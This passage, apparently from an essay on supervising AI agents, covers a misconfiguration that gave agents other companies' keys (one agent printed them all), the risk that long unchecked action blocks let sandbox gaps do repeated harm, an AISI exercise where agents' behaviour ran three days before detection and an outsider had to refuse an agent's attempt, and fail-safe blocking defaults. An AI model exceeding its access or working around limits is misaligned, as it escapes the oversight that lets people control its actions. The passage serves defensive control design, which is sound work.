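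People also make mistakes when they build limits. Dhuri accidentally gave every agent the access keys of four AI companies, so the agents ran under a looser limit than he had designed. One agent printed all the keys while listing its settings, but none of the agents used another company's key.

Long blocks make such failures worse. Suppose a sandbox has an unnoticed gap, and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm through it. The supervisor can expect one such event in 10,000 actions, whatever the block length. With blocks of 20 actions, the agent takes about ten more actions on average before anyone checks. With blocks of 500, it takes about 250, and it may repeat the harm or build on it. A supervisor who lengthens the blocks because of a sandbox is therefore relying on the sandbox both to prevent harm and to make late discovery acceptable.

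Monitoring during the block can shorten that interval. AISI had no monitor dedicated to watching the exercise live. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. In the most serious case, a person outside the institute had to recognise and refuse what the agent was attempting. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen and will require a specific justification for internet access.

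A limit should also hold when no human is available. AWS advises that if nobody answers an approval request in time, the system should default to a safe action, usually blocking the operation. Claude Code's automatic check stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and refers the matter to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run. An agent that keeps hitting the same limit may have a harmless reason, but a person should find out why before the agent finds a way around it.
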